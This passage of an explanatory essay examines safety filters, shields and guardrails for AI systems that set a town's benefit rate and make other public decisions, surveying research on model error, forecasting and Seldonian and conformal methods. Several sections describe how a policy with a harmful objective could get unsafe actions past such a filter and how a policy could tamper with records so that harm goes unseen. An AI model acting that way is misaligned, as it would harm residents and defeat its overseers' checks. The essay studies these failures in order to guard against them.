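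A better way to deal with the enormous number of calls is to have a planner solve a small model, such as the 1,000-state version of the town, exactly and without sampling. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review of similar safeguards, describes calculations whose running time is proportional to the number of states, actions and steps. It reports that current methods can handle billions of states, partly because a safety model can leave out anything irrelevant to safety, such as the temperature in a drone's model. The town's model can leave out less because its safety floor depends on every resident's welfare.

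Solving the model exactly removes the terms with K, C and H from α. The survey error remains, and with 8,500 assessors it accounts for the 0.25 in the table above. The low rate, whose estimated value is 6.0, then passes only if the model term is also at most 0.25, which requires an error below about 3 × 10⁻⁶ nats. The computational problem can therefore be solved for a coarse model, but the model's accuracy limits the method.

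### What a safe action promises

The guarantee is about the best policy the town could follow from next year on, but the black box will still choose the rate. For example, a rate might keep average satisfaction at 0.20 while the reserves grow, so that the best achievable score is always 6. Its value is 0.2 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.6, so it passes the filter if α is no more than 0.1. The policy could choose this rate every year and give the town a score of 2 forever, even though every decision was safe. The theorem therefore guarantees less than Berdoz and Wattenhofer claim on their web page about the paper, where they write that each action of a safe policy "maintains social welfare above a specified threshold".

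An action can also be safe on average over next states and still risk catastrophe. If a rate leaves the town with an achievable score of 6 five times out of six and a score of 0 otherwise, the average is 5 and the rate meets the definition of safe. A policy that chose such a rate every year would have a 97 percent chance of ruining the town within 20 years, even if the planner made no mistakes. The actual filter is a little stricter because it uses U_max, but with α = 0 it would still allow a one-in-12 chance of ruin each year, or 82 percent over 20 years.

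The planner's 5 percent chance of failure applies to each rate separately, and it builds up to about 64 percent over 20 independent decisions. If two of the three rates are unsafe, the chance that the planner allows at least one could be 10 percent in a single year, and a policy with a harmful objective would pick it. The council can fix this by dividing δ by 60, for three rates and 20 years, which keeps the total chance of failure below 5 percent. Since δ appears only inside a logarithm, this would increase the sampling errors in the 16-year calculation by less than 1 percent. If the council surveys the same residents every year, failures won't be independent, and an unrepresentative panel could cause repeated mistakes.

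### When the policy stops

A policy that always outputs a single rate will stop as soon as the filter blocks that rate, even if both of the others are safe. Under the 2024 definition, the filter only rescales the policy's probabilities, and the policy gives the other two rates a probability of zero. The review of shields suggests that the filter could give the policy a list of safe actions to choose from, or take the policy's second choice if the policy ranks its options.

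It is more serious if no rate passes, because the town could then lose its policy when it is in the most trouble. Berdoz and Wattenhofer say that when the policy stops, society is, with high probability, not in a destructive state, presumably because all the earlier actions were safe. But those actions were safe only on average, so bad luck could still have taken the town into a destructive state. From there, no rate has a true value above 5 and the cut-off is at least 5.5, so the filter will block all three rates unless the planner makes a mistake.

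Stopping also has consequences. If nobody sets a rate and the benefit lapses, residents in need may be worse off than under any of the three rates. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends choosing a fallback, such as braking or landing for a drone, or allowing only the safest available action. A town has no equivalent of landing, though it could keep last year's rate, hand the decision to the council or use the rate with the highest estimate. The theorem covers none of these options. The council would have to add the fallback to the world model as a fourth action and check its effects like those of any other.

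### Shields in reinforcement learning

Engineers have worked on similar filters for longer, mostly for robots and games. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) proposed generating such a filter, called a shield, automatically from a specification in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the reserves never fall below zero".

The strictest shields treat the environment as an opponent. An algorithm first marks the unsafe states, then repeatedly marks every state from which the opponent could force the system into a marked state, until there are none left to mark. The shield allows only actions that are certain to avoid marked states. The town's solvency gatekeeper is a shield of this kind because it assumes the lowest income and the highest cost every year.

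If every action carries some risk, such a shield blocks everything. A probabilistic shield instead allows an action if later actions could still keep the total chance of disaster below a limit. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out a weakness in this rule. Suppose the high rate has an 8 percent chance of bankrupting the town each year, the low rate has none, and the council's limit is 10 percent over 20 years. The shield allows the high rate this year because the town could use the low rate from then on, keeping the total at 8 percent. It allows the high rate every following year for the same reason, and after 20 years of high rates the chance of bankruptcy is 81 percent. Berdoz and Wattenhofer's filter has the same weakness because it also assumes the best possible behaviour after the current action.

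Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that no shield can solve this problem perfectly. For any limit between 0 and 1, there is a situation in which a shield must either let an unsafe policy through or interfere with a safe one. In a version of their example set in the town, next year will bring a boom or a recession with equal probability, the high rate would ruin the town in either, and the council accepts a 50 percent chance of ruin. A policy that sets the high rate in only one of the two is therefore acceptable, but a policy that sets it in both is not. If a recession comes and the policy proposes the high rate, the shield can't tell whether the policy would also have proposed it in a boom.

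A council could run a copy of its policy on the imaginary boom to find out, but this works only if the policy behaves the same way in a simulation. Heck and colleagues look for shields that work when the policy is unknown. Their pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the years that didn't happen. It is always safe, but in their experiments it permitted only what the strictest shields permit. Another version starts strict and adds exceptions one at a time, based on choices that policies made in the past, as long as the worst-case total risk stays within the limit. This shield is safe and much more permissive, but it may need many recorded histories. A town has only one, so it would need simulated ones. The shield can also learn while in use, but only between complete runs, because updating it partway through a run can let unsafe policies through.

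Another solution is a risk budget, as in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026), where the shield tracks how much risk the policy may still take. The town's budget is 10 percent, and setting the high rate once uses 8 percent. If the town survives, the remaining budget y must satisfy 0.08 + 0.92 × y ≤ 0.10, so y is at most about 2.2 percent. That isn't enough for a second high rate, so the 20-year limit holds whatever the policy chooses.

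### What each method assumes the council knows

Most of this work began by assuming a known model of the environment, and much recent research tries to weaken that assumption. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, 2026) studies systems whose designers know which events can follow each action but not how likely they are. The shield may be very restrictive at first and then adapts as estimates of these probabilities improve. *RECREG* (2026) offers three versions of a shield. The first uses exact probabilities and guarantees safety from the start of training. The second estimates the probabilities from data, so its guarantee is statistical. The third has no model and learns directly how dangerous each action is. Its only guarantee is that these estimates eventually converge, and a town could be ruined before they do.

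Hamel-De le Court and colleagues replace each unknown probability with an interval that is likely to contain it, then build a shield that is safe for every combination of probabilities within the intervals. In tests on a media-streaming problem and two games, including Pacman, these shields met their safety targets. Shields that treated the estimated probabilities as exact often missed the targets when there was little data. With small samples, however, the intervals were sometimes too wide to build a robust shield at all. Each measurement used only 15 evaluation runs, but the safety guarantee comes from a proof.

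All of these methods were designed for physical systems or simulations. *FormIDEAble* (Lestingi, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2026) deals with people, although on a much smaller scale than a government does. A rescue robot finds someone who has fallen during an evacuation and must either ask a nearby survivor to help or call a professional first responder. *FormIDEAble* models this choice, including travel times and the probability that the survivor will agree, and computes the strategy with the lowest expected cost among those that meet a safety requirement with at least a given probability.

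Lestingi and colleagues tested it in 4,000 runs of a separate evacuation simulator. With 800 evacuees and nine first responders, evacuations were faster than with no robot or with a robot that always asked survivors for help. They took about as long as with a robot that always called professionals, but needed fewer professionals. In the more varied scenarios, most differences in evacuation time were negligible. The system predicted whether help would arrive in time with precision and recall of at least 93 percent. Its longest calculations took a little over two seconds on average.

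When one survivor could help only one of two victims, a strategy that minimised rescue time did not consistently make a child more likely to be rescued first. When the researchers made this a requirement, the probability rose substantially and rescues took slightly longer. The town would likewise have to name anyone it wants to protect in its safety requirement.

FormIDEAble computes the whole strategy itself, whereas a shield supervises a black-box policy. People also have to build its model by hand. A predictor trained on 100 simulated evacuations estimates the probability that a survivor will help, and Lestingi and colleagues leave the effect of prediction errors on the guarantee to future work.

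| Method | What it assumes known | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Strict shield | Every event that could follow each action | The system never reaches an unsafe state |
| Hamel-De le Court and colleagues | Samples for every action in every state, and some knowledge of which events are possible | The chance of disaster stays below a limit, with stated confidence |
| Lestingi and colleagues | A hand-built model and predictions of how people will respond | The strategy meets the requirement with a given probability, if the model is right |
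| Berdoz and Wattenhofer | An approximate model, a limit on its error and a sample of residents' utilities | A good future remains achievable on average, with probability 1 − δ for each action |

Berdoz and Wattenhofer's method is unusual in allowing for error in the model of a whole society, but its allowance is crude. Suppose the model gives the employer an 11 percent chance of closing when the true chance is 10 percent, and a closure would lower satisfaction from 0.60 to 0.40 and the best achievable score from 6 to 4. This error changes a rate's estimated value by about 0.02 for each year of look-ahead, or at most 0.2 in total. The margin α allows 3.2 for it, because the formula covers even the error of confusing the best possible town with the worst. Calculating the worst case within intervals, as the robust shields do, would allow only for differences that exist in the model, so the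 filter could approve many more rates.

The council would still need intervals that contain the true probabilities. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues drew between 10 and 20,000 samples from a simulator for every action in every state, whereas the council would get one sample a year, for one rate, in whatever state the town was in. The researchers also had to assume that they knew either which events were possible or the smallest probability any possible event could have, since no number of samples can prove that an unseen event is impossible.

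## Obtaining a model of society and bounding its errors

Berdoz and Wattenhofer's filter needs a model of the town and a limit on that model's error. For one state and one rate, the error is the KL divergence

KL(p ‖ p̂) = sum over next states s′ of p(s′) × ln(p(s′) / p̂(s′))

where p is the true probability and p̂ is the model's. The theorems use its largest value over all states and rates.

### Why the council can't measure the error

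The formula contains p, so anyone who could calculate it would already have the true model. The council can only measure how well its model predicted what happened. A common score is −ln of the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome, so lower is better. Suppose the town's largest employer has a 10 percent chance of closing each year and the model puts it at 12 percent. Over many years, the model's average score will be about 0.327, while a perfect model would score 0.325, because even a perfect model can't predict the year of the closure. The error is the difference, 0.002 nats. The council sees only the 0.327 and can't tell how much of it is due to chance.

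If the council has two models, it can subtract one's average score from the other's. The part due to chance cancels out, so the council learns which model is closer to the truth, but not whether either is good enough. Comparisons in training on human feedback have the same limitation.

The council could also count outcomes. If k next states are possible and the council has seen n outcomes for one state and one rate, the error of a sensible frequency table is typically about (k − 1)/(2n). The town gets one outcome a year, and with ten possible next states the council would need about 4,500 to reduce the error to 0.001 nats, roughly the loosest limit at which the filter can approve anything.

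### One event with a probability of zero

Suppose the employer's true chance of closing each year is one in 30. Thirty years of records then have a 36 percent chance of containing no closure, in which case a model that copies them will give closure a probability of zero.

| Model's probability of closure | Error in nats |
|---|---|
| 0 | infinite |
| 1 in a million | 0.31 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.085 |
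| 1 in 100 | 0.017 |
| 1 in 32 | 0.00007 |

The error in the first row is infinite because the formula divides by the model's probability, which is zero. The last row uses Laplace's rule of thumb, which adds to the records one imaginary year with a closure and one without. The rule has a small error here by luck, and its error would be 0.027 nats if the true chance were one in 1,000.

If the model assigns zero probability to an event that can happen, its error is infinite. Berdoz and Wattenhofer cap the effect of an infinite error, but at the cap the filter's safety margin is still at least 200 on a scale from 0 to 10. Because the margin depends on the largest error anywhere, a single zero affects every decision. Even if the event could only follow the high rate with empty reserves, the filter would block all three rates in an ordinary year.

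The council could reserve some probability for events that nobody has listed and assume that they are as bad as possible, but even a small probability can lower scores substantially. If the town would otherwise stay at an average satisfaction of 0.60 forever, a 1 percent chance each year of dropping to zero permanently lowers its score from 6.0 to 5.45. With a floor of 5, the filter requires a score of at least 5.5, so it would block every rate.

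Berdoz and Wattenhofer suggest a conservative estimate but don't specify what to base it on. Part of it can rest on arithmetic, since the benefit bill is exactly the rate times the number of claimants. For the rest, the council would need records from similar towns, experiments, and the model's forecasts, recorded before the results came in. How much this evidence can establish depends on how predictable people are.

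### How predictable lives are

In 2017 the Fragile Families Challenge invited researchers to predict six outcomes for American 15-year-olds, including school grades and material hardship in their household. The researchers could use data on more than 4,200 families going back to each child's birth. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports that all 160 submitted models did poorly. According to *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), the best models reached an R² of only about 0.2 for several outcomes, meaning that their predictions explained about a fifth of the variation between people. Guessing the average for everyone would score 0, and perfect predictions would score 1.

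To check whether the six outcomes were an unlucky choice, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, predicted 484 outcomes from the same study, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31 percent of outcomes the chosen model did no better than guessing the average. Household income was among the most predictable outcomes, but even its R² of 0.53 reduces the typical error by only about a third. The median gain in R² from using the elaborate models instead of a regression on a single variable was only 0.01.

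These results come from standard methods applied to half the sample, about 2,100 families. Newer methods or larger government registers might do better, but a larger dataset isn't always better. Cantrell and colleagues cite a study in which a small survey predicted births and adoptions better than a large register, mainly because the survey recorded whether people intended to have children. A town might learn more by asking its employers about their plans than by buying another database.

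Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families in depth to find out why the Challenge had gone so badly (*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, 2024). An earlier version, *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023), describes 114 interviews with 73 people. It distinguishes irreducible error, which no method could remove given the available data, from learning error, which better methods or more data could reduce.

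A world model only has to predict how likely each outcome is, not which one will happen. If closures come in one year out of 30 and the model assigns them a probability of 1/30 each year, its KL divergence is zero, even though nobody knows which year it will be. So a good world model can have a low R². But a low R² does mean that the model has to spread its probability over many outcomes, and the council then has to check all of them.

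Averages also matter more to the town than individual outcomes. In Cantrell and colleagues' data, composite measures such as a hardship scale were somewhat more predictable than single answers, with a median R² of 0.06 compared with 0.02. Across a million residents, individual bad luck nearly cancels out, but shared bad luck such as a recession doesn't, and neither does a mistake about how a benefit rate affects people.

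### Forecasting what a policy will do

Language models have become good at forecasting policy effects. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues) used GPT-4 to simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, which equalled or beat human forecasters. However, reading a short text in a survey is very different from living on a benefit. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) covered 276 experiments on behaviour in real settings and reported 78 percent accuracy, with lower accuracy on topics such as ethnicity and social norms.

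The best evidence for a council is *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, November 2026). Vivalt gave language models the published plans of economic studies and asked them to forecast the results numerically, using only studies whose results came out after the models' training data ended. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 questions from 21 papers with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for always guessing the average effect from the other papers. The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate. For five of the six models, ranges meant to contain the result 80 percent of the time did so 75 to 83 percent of the time, and forecasts with wider ranges tended to have larger errors.

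This is accurate enough to help a council choose which policies to try, but not nearly accurate enough for the filter. If satisfaction has a standard deviation of 0.25 across residents, GPT-6 Astra's mean error of 0.098 standard deviations is about 0.025 on the town's scale. If an error of that size lasted forever, it would shift a rate's score by 0.25. Ranges that are right about 80 percent of the time also give little information about the rare disasters that a safety guarantee is mostly about.

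The questions may also have been easier to forecast than the town's. Vivalt started with 14,103 questions but could use only 1,459, mostly because the rest had no clear match in the published results. Vivalt notes that studies with detailed plans may be the easiest to forecast. Nearly all the studies were randomised trials, which usually compare some people who get a treatment with others who don't, but a town that pays everyone a higher rate may also change its rents, wages and population.

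### Simulated residents

The council could build a simulated population and try each rate on it, rather than forecast the effect directly. Some companies sell "digital twins", language models that imitate particular people. In an early study, twins based on two-hour interviews matched people's survey answers 85 percent as well as the people matched their own answers when asked again.

*Digital twins are funhouse mirrors* (Peng, Brucks and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test. It used a language model to build twins of real Americans from each person's answers to more than 500 questions. The people and their twins then answered new questions in 19 studies with 164 outcomes. Across people, the correlation between a person's answer and the twin's averaged 0.20. On a scale where 1 is perfect and random answers score 0.63, the twins scored 0.748, and the same model scored 0.734 with no information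 about the person.

The twins' averages were also off, by 0.352 standard deviations. Peng and colleagues calculate that this is about as accurate as asking ten real people. If satisfaction has a standard deviation of 0.25, the error is 0.09 on the town's scale, whereas a survey of 740 residents would be within 0.05. The twins' answers also varied too little in 154 of the 164 outcomes, so a model built from them would probably underestimate the probability of extreme outcomes.

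Some of the distortions are especially problematic for a benefits policy. Twins were more accurate for people with higher incomes and more education, who are less likely to need the benefit. They also showed better quantitative reasoning and more willingness to pay taxes for healthcare than the people they copied. Most of the tests used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. Switching to several other models, including GPT-5, didn't help much, but Peng and colleagues didn't test the newest models in Vivalt's study.

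Vivalt's forecasts are of differences, such as how much a payment changes people's savings, while Peng and colleagues' averages are levels. A model that makes the same error about satisfaction under all three rates still ranks them correctly, but the filter needs accurate levels because it compares satisfaction under each rate with a fixed floor.

### The Lucas critique

A model that fits every past year can still fail under a new policy. Schlegelmilch and Dome (2026) found in *Snake Oil or Panacea?* that language-model methods for predicting behaviour could pass standard validation tests and then predict badly under new experimental conditions, sometimes getting the direction of an effect wrong. Robert Lucas gave economists a reason to expect such failures in the 1970s, when he argued that people base their behaviour partly on what they expect the government to do, so patterns recorded under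 one policy may not hold under another.

Suppose past councils set the high rate only in recessions and dropped it soon afterwards. Residents knew it wouldn't last, so few changed their plans, and there were never more than 50,000 claimants. The AI policy instead sets the high rate whenever reserves reach $50 million. Once people notice, some work fewer hours, some employers cut wages because the benefit makes up the difference, and families move in from neighbouring towns. The number of claimants rises to 70,000, and at $1,400 each the high rate costs $98 million instead of $70 million. With $50 million in reserves and $20 million in income, the town ends the year $28 million short. The solvency gatekeeper would have approved the high rate, because its proof assumed at most 50,000 claimants.

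The records accurately described how residents respond to a high rate that they expect to be temporary. Berdoz and Wattenhofer's framework can accommodate the critique only if the state includes residents' expectations, because the policy that will set future rates can affect what happens next year only through those expectations. Nobody can observe them directly, although residents could report them in a survey.

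### A tax policy learned in a simulator

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021), a Salesforce project, tried to get around the critique by letting simulated people adapt. In its simulation, four or ten agents gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses for money. Each agent learns by trial and error to maximise its own utility, which rises with after-tax income and falls with work, while a planner learns to set income tax rates that maximise social welfare. To keep training stable, the agents practise under random taxes before the planner starts to optimise.

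In a simple economy where theory provides the best tax, the planner found that tax. In the four-agent world, it beat the Saez formula, a leading result in tax theory, by 8 percent on a welfare measure that favours the poor and by 12 percent on equality multiplied by productivity. With ten agents, the gains were about 2 and 9 percent. The planner did better than the formula even though the agents learned to avoid tax by shifting income between years.

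Even complete data can produce misleading estimates. The Saez formula requires an estimate of how strongly incomes respond to taxes. In a simulated economy with four inhabitants and perfect records, a standard regression estimated this figure at about 0.87, but the formula worked best with a value of about 3. Zheng and colleagues attribute much of the gap to trade between agents, which the usual definition of this response ignores.

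The project also tested a learned tax on people. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) paid Americans on a crowdwork site to play a version of the game in groups of four. They left out trading because none of the interfaces they tried was usable enough, and divided the income brackets by three because people produced less than the trained agents. The learned tax did about as well as the Saez formula on equality multiplied by productivity, and significantly better than all the alternatives on welfare weighted towards the poor.

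A tax schedule learned from simulated agents worked for people without retraining, though only in a similar game. The test used a fixed schedule, so it didn't show that the planner's main advantage, changing rates as the economy changes, carries over to people. People also behaved in ways the agents hadn't, such as walling one another off from resources. The 2021 paper says the results "are not ready to be implemented as real-world policy". A follow-up, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), describes itself as a proof of concept and doesn't endorse its policies for real use.

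Zheng and colleagues write that their framework doesn't suffer from the Lucas critique. That seems true only inside the simulator, where agents are perfectly selfish optimisers and can respond only in ways the simulator allows. They can't emigrate, for example. Rawat makes the same objection, noting that the ranking of tax policies depends on nobody responding in ways that aren't modelled.

### Bounding harm without knowing which theory is true

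The council could list several theories of the town, hoping that one is true, instead of looking for a single accurate model. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) shows how to limit the risk of an action in this case. Each theory starts with a prior probability, which Bayes' rule raises or lowers as data come in. A guardrail then evaluates each action using the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible.

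To decide which theories are still plausible, it ranks them from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the total for that theory and all those above it. (This α has nothing to do with the filter's margin.) The result is:

If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance of harm never exceeds the highest chance of harm under any theory kept.

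The proof uses the fact that, although unlucky data can make the true theory look implausible, the chance that its probability ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ. As long as the probability stays above that level, the guardrail keeps the true theory, so the most pessimistic theory it keeps is at least as pessimistic as the true one.

Suppose the council starts with three equally likely theories about the employer, and after some years of data they look like this:

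| Theory | Probability now | Chance that the high rate bankrupts the town |
|---|---|---|
| The employer is secure | 90% | 1% |
| It is in slow decline | 8% | 5% |
| It is preparing to leave | 2% | 40% |

The average chance of bankruptcy, weighted by probability, is 2.1 percent. For a 95 percent guarantee, α must be below 0.05 × 1/3, or about 0.017. All three theories pass that test, so the bound is 40 percent. A council that accepts a 10 percent risk would allow the high rate if it used the average, but not if it used the bound. Setting α at 0.05 would drop the third theory and lower the bound to 5 percent, but the council would lose the guarantee.

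Unlike Berdoz and Wattenhofer's filter, this method doesn't need anyone to supply a figure for the model's error, and its δ covers every year at once instead of each decision separately. The risks of the approved actions still add up, however. The data don't have to be independent. For independent data, the paper has a simpler rule that needs no α, but it holds only after enough observations, and the theorem doesn't give the number required.

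This approach assumes that the true theory is on the list. No amount of data can bring back a missing theory, just as no amount of data can raise the zero in the table of closure probabilities. If none of the council's theories allows for families moving in to claim the benefit, even the most pessimistic one may be too optimistic. A longer list makes an omission less likely, but each theory then starts with a smaller probability, so α has to be smaller, which makes the guardrail more cautious.

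Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a game in which an agent repeatedly picks one of ten options with unknown average rewards. If a reward is too high, the game "explodes" and ends, which imitates a conflict between profit and safety. There were 1,024 possible theories, all equally likely at first, so a 95 percent guarantee would need an α below 0.00005. Over 10,000 games, guardrails with α close to zero prevented explosions but rejected almost every action, so the agent earned very little. With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely rejected an action and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as using the weighted average. The guarantee therefore seems to hold mainly where the guardrail is too strict to be useful, at least in this game. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among their open problems. They also have no efficient way yet to calculate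 the probabilities for realistic theories.

Another problem is that recorded harm can differ from actual harm. If a policy shortens the poverty register by discouraging people from signing up, the data fit "poverty fell" and "recorded poverty fell" equally well. The paper proposes keeping both theories and counting tampering with the records as a harm in itself. This can work only if the guardrail blocks the first instance of tampering, because afterwards the data favour the theory about records.

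### Decisions that a model could support

A model is most likely to be accurate enough when the same decision comes up thousands of times, its results arrive quickly, and people have little reason to change their behaviour in response. For example, the town could let an AI system choose which of three reminder letters to send to claimants whose forms are late. If the system first assigns the letters at random to 50,000 claimants of ten types, it gets about 1,700 results for each combination of letter and type. With only two outcomes, returned or not returned, the typical error is about 0.0003 nats, below the filter's limit of 0.001. The council can repeat the experiment every year in case people start ignoring the letters.

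Next month's benefit bill is another good candidate, because the council knows the rate and can count the claimants. Forecasting the reserves a year ahead is harder but still plausible if the council allows a wide range for the number of claimants and the rate changes only slightly.

Setting the yearly rate to protect residents' satisfaction over decades meets none of these conditions. No evidence so far justifies telling the council that a language model's probabilities are within 0.001 nats of the truth in every state the town could reach, even though language models may well predict the rate's effects better than the council's own economists.

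## Using safeguards that do not need a model of society

The town gets one result a year from setting the benefit rate, but many public decisions concern one person at a time, such as whether to approve a claim, release a defendant before trial or offer a patient a treatment. These decisions leave thousands of records, which a council can use to test a rule without modelling how the town works.

### Releasing a rule only if it passes a test

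A machine-learning algorithm normally returns whichever rule does best on its data. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, proposed algorithms that can also return nothing. They call them Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user defines a measure g of undesirable behaviour, which is above zero if a rule is unacceptable, and the algorithm must satisfy

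Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

where D is the data and a(D) is the rule that algorithm a produces from them. If the council could repeat the whole process many times with new data, at most a share δ of the repetitions would release an unacceptable rule.

Suppose the town wants a rule that decides benefit claims and wrongly refuses at most 5 percent of them. Caseworkers have established the right answer for 10,000 past claims, and δ is 0.05.

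1. The algorithm sets aside a random 8,000 claims and uses the other 2,000 to choose a candidate rule.
2. It applies the candidate to the 8,000 claims and counts the wrong refusals.
3. It adds a margin for luck. Hoeffding's inequality gives √(ln(1/δ) / 2n) = √(3.0 / 16,000), or 1.4 percentage points.
4. If the total is at most 5 percent, it releases the rule. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

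A candidate that wrongly refuses 3.4 percent of the test claims gets a bound of 4.8 percent and passes. One that wrongly refuses 4.2 percent gets a bound of 5.6 percent and fails, although its true rate is probably below 5 percent. Thomas and colleagues also describe "quasi-Seldonian" algorithms, which use Student's t-test. The t-test gives a smaller margin but is only approximately valid. With it, the second candidate's bound would be 4.6 percent and the candidate would pass. In this example, the council could instead use the Clopper-Pearson bound, which gives almost the same figure and requires no approximation, because each claim is either wrongly refused or not.

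In a made-up hiring problem, the strict algorithm needed about 300,000 records to return a rule more than half the time, while the approximate one needed about 10,000.

The algorithm must choose a rule using one set of claims and test it on another, because otherwise it would favour rules that happened to do well on the test. For the same reason, the council can't keep trying candidates on the same 8,000 claims until one passes. Each unacceptable candidate has up to a 5 percent chance of passing, so with 20 of them the chance that at least one passes could be as high as 100 percent. After a failure, the council needs new claims or a stricter test.

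Thomas and colleagues tried the approach on records of 43,303 students in Brazil, predicting university grades from nine entrance exams. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The gap was about 0.3 points on a four-point scale, according to the team's web page, UMass' *AI Safety*. With a limit of 0.05 points and 95 percent confidence, the quasi-Seldonian algorithms kept within the limit and never returned "No Solution Found". In a related task, the team tested five definitions of fairness. Each of two existing fairness methods violated at least one definition, while the Seldonian algorithms reliably enforced all five. (Some definitions of fairness contradict one another. If a council demands two that do, the algorithm should usually return nothing, which is a useful answer.)

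Another version of the Seldonian algorithm handles sequences of decisions. It guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that a new policy won't make a specified harm more common than under the present policy. In tests on insulin doses for simulated patients with type 1 diabetes, a standard algorithm often proposed doses that made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it could improve on the initial policy with one to five months of data.

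This comes closest to what the town needs for its yearly rate, but each day of a patient's treatment counted as one complete record, while a complete record for the benefit rate might be twenty years long.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the same test to language models. The algorithm trains a candidate model on part of the data, then uses the rest to compute an upper bound on the model's unsafe behaviour. This gives RLHF the absolute limit that comparisons alone can't provide, although the limit still applies only to an average.

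"No Solution Found" is acceptable only if the council has a fallback. It has one for claims, because caseworkers can keep deciding them as before.

### Limiting how many people a treatment harms

A rule can improve the average result and still harm many people. If a treatment helps 60 percent of a group and harms the other 40 percent equally, treating everyone raises the average. Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, instead limit the chance of harming each new person:

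Pr(Y(π(X)) < Y(0)) ≤ h

X describes the person, π(X) is 1 if the policy treats them and 0 if it doesn't, and Y(1) and Y(0) are their outcomes with and without treatment, each either good (1) or bad (0). The formula means that the chance of treating someone whom the treatment harms is at most h.

The method builds on conformal prediction, a family of techniques that can attach a guaranteed error rate to any model's scores, even bad ones. The guarantee comes from ranking. Suppose 999 past participants and one newcomer come from the same population, and a computer ranks them by some score. The newcomer is equally likely to be in each of the 1,000 places, and so has a 5 percent chance of being in the first 50. The newcomer's place divided by 1,000 is a conformal p-value.

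To see how this limits harm, suppose the town wants to offer jobseekers a training course. A good outcome is having a job a year later. The course harms people who would have found a job without it but don't find one after taking it, perhaps because they stopped applying. The council has run a trial in which it chose at random who took the course.

Nobody can identify the people the course harms, because nobody sees the same person both with and without it. But the trial narrows down who they could be. Among people who took the course, it can only have harmed those who didn't find work. Taking it could also have harmed some of the people who didn't take it, but only those who found work without it.

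Say 15 percent found work without the course and 25 percent found work after it. Possible victims then make up 15 percent of the first group and 75 percent of the second, so the first group gives a much tighter limit. (Jin and Egami make this choice separately for each type of person, based on a model's predictions.) The council takes 999 people from the first group, of whom 150 found work. A model trained on other participants gives everyone a score, which is higher for people who are likely to gain a lot from the course with little risk. For each newcomer, the council calculates

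p = (1 + number of possible victims who score at least as high as the newcomer) / (1 + 999)

and offers the course if p is at most h, here 5 percent. If 30 possible victims score at least as high, p is 3.1 percent and the newcomer gets an offer. If 60 do, p is 6.1 percent and they don't.

The proof uses a line-up that nobody could draw up in practice. The people the course would harm come first, from the highest score to the lowest, and everyone else follows. The newcomer still has at most a 5 percent chance of being among the first 50. If the course would harm the newcomer, the only people ahead of them are others it would harm whose scores are at least as high. The council's count includes all of those people, so p is at least the newcomer's place divided by 1,000. Therefore p can be 5 percent or less only if the newcomer is among the first 50. A bad model doesn't invalidate this argument,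 but it makes the council offer the course to fewer people or to the wrong ones.

The limit is a share of everyone the council assesses, not of those it treats. If the council offered the course to a random 5 percent of jobseekers, it would meet the guarantee even if the course harmed all of them. The probability is also an average over all the trials the council might have run, so an unlucky trial could produce a policy that harms more than 5 percent. A Seldonian algorithm's δ directly limits the chance of getting such a policy.

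Without a randomised trial, the council can use existing records to estimate how likely each person was to get the course. The guarantee then holds only approximately, for large samples, and requires either those estimates or the model of outcomes to be accurate. In simulations where both were wrong, the harm rate sometimes moderately exceeded the limit.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

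Jin and Egami applied the method to an experiment in which people described a conspiracy theory they believed and then talked to ChatGPT. At random, some had a conversation meant to change their minds and others had a neutral one. On average, the persuasive conversation reduced belief by 20 percent for at least two months. In the new analysis, a good outcome was a belief score below 50 afterwards, and the harm limit was 2.5 percent. The method then chose whom to treat among 667 participants it had not learned from:

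| Who gets the persuasive conversation | People treated | Estimated harm rate | Share ending below 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0% | 10.0% |
| A random 2.5 percent | 16 | 0.1% | 10.4% |
| Chosen by conformal policy learning | 605 | 2.5% | 25.4% |
| Everybody | 667 | 3.9% | 27.4% |

Leaving out 62 people meant about 13 fewer good outcomes. The benefit of leaving them out is less certain. The harm rates are estimates of an upper bound, with standard errors of about one percentage point, so treating everybody may also have harmed fewer than 2.5 percent. The definition of harm is also narrow. If the conversation raised someone's belief from 60 to 90, that would not count as harm, because both scores are above 50.

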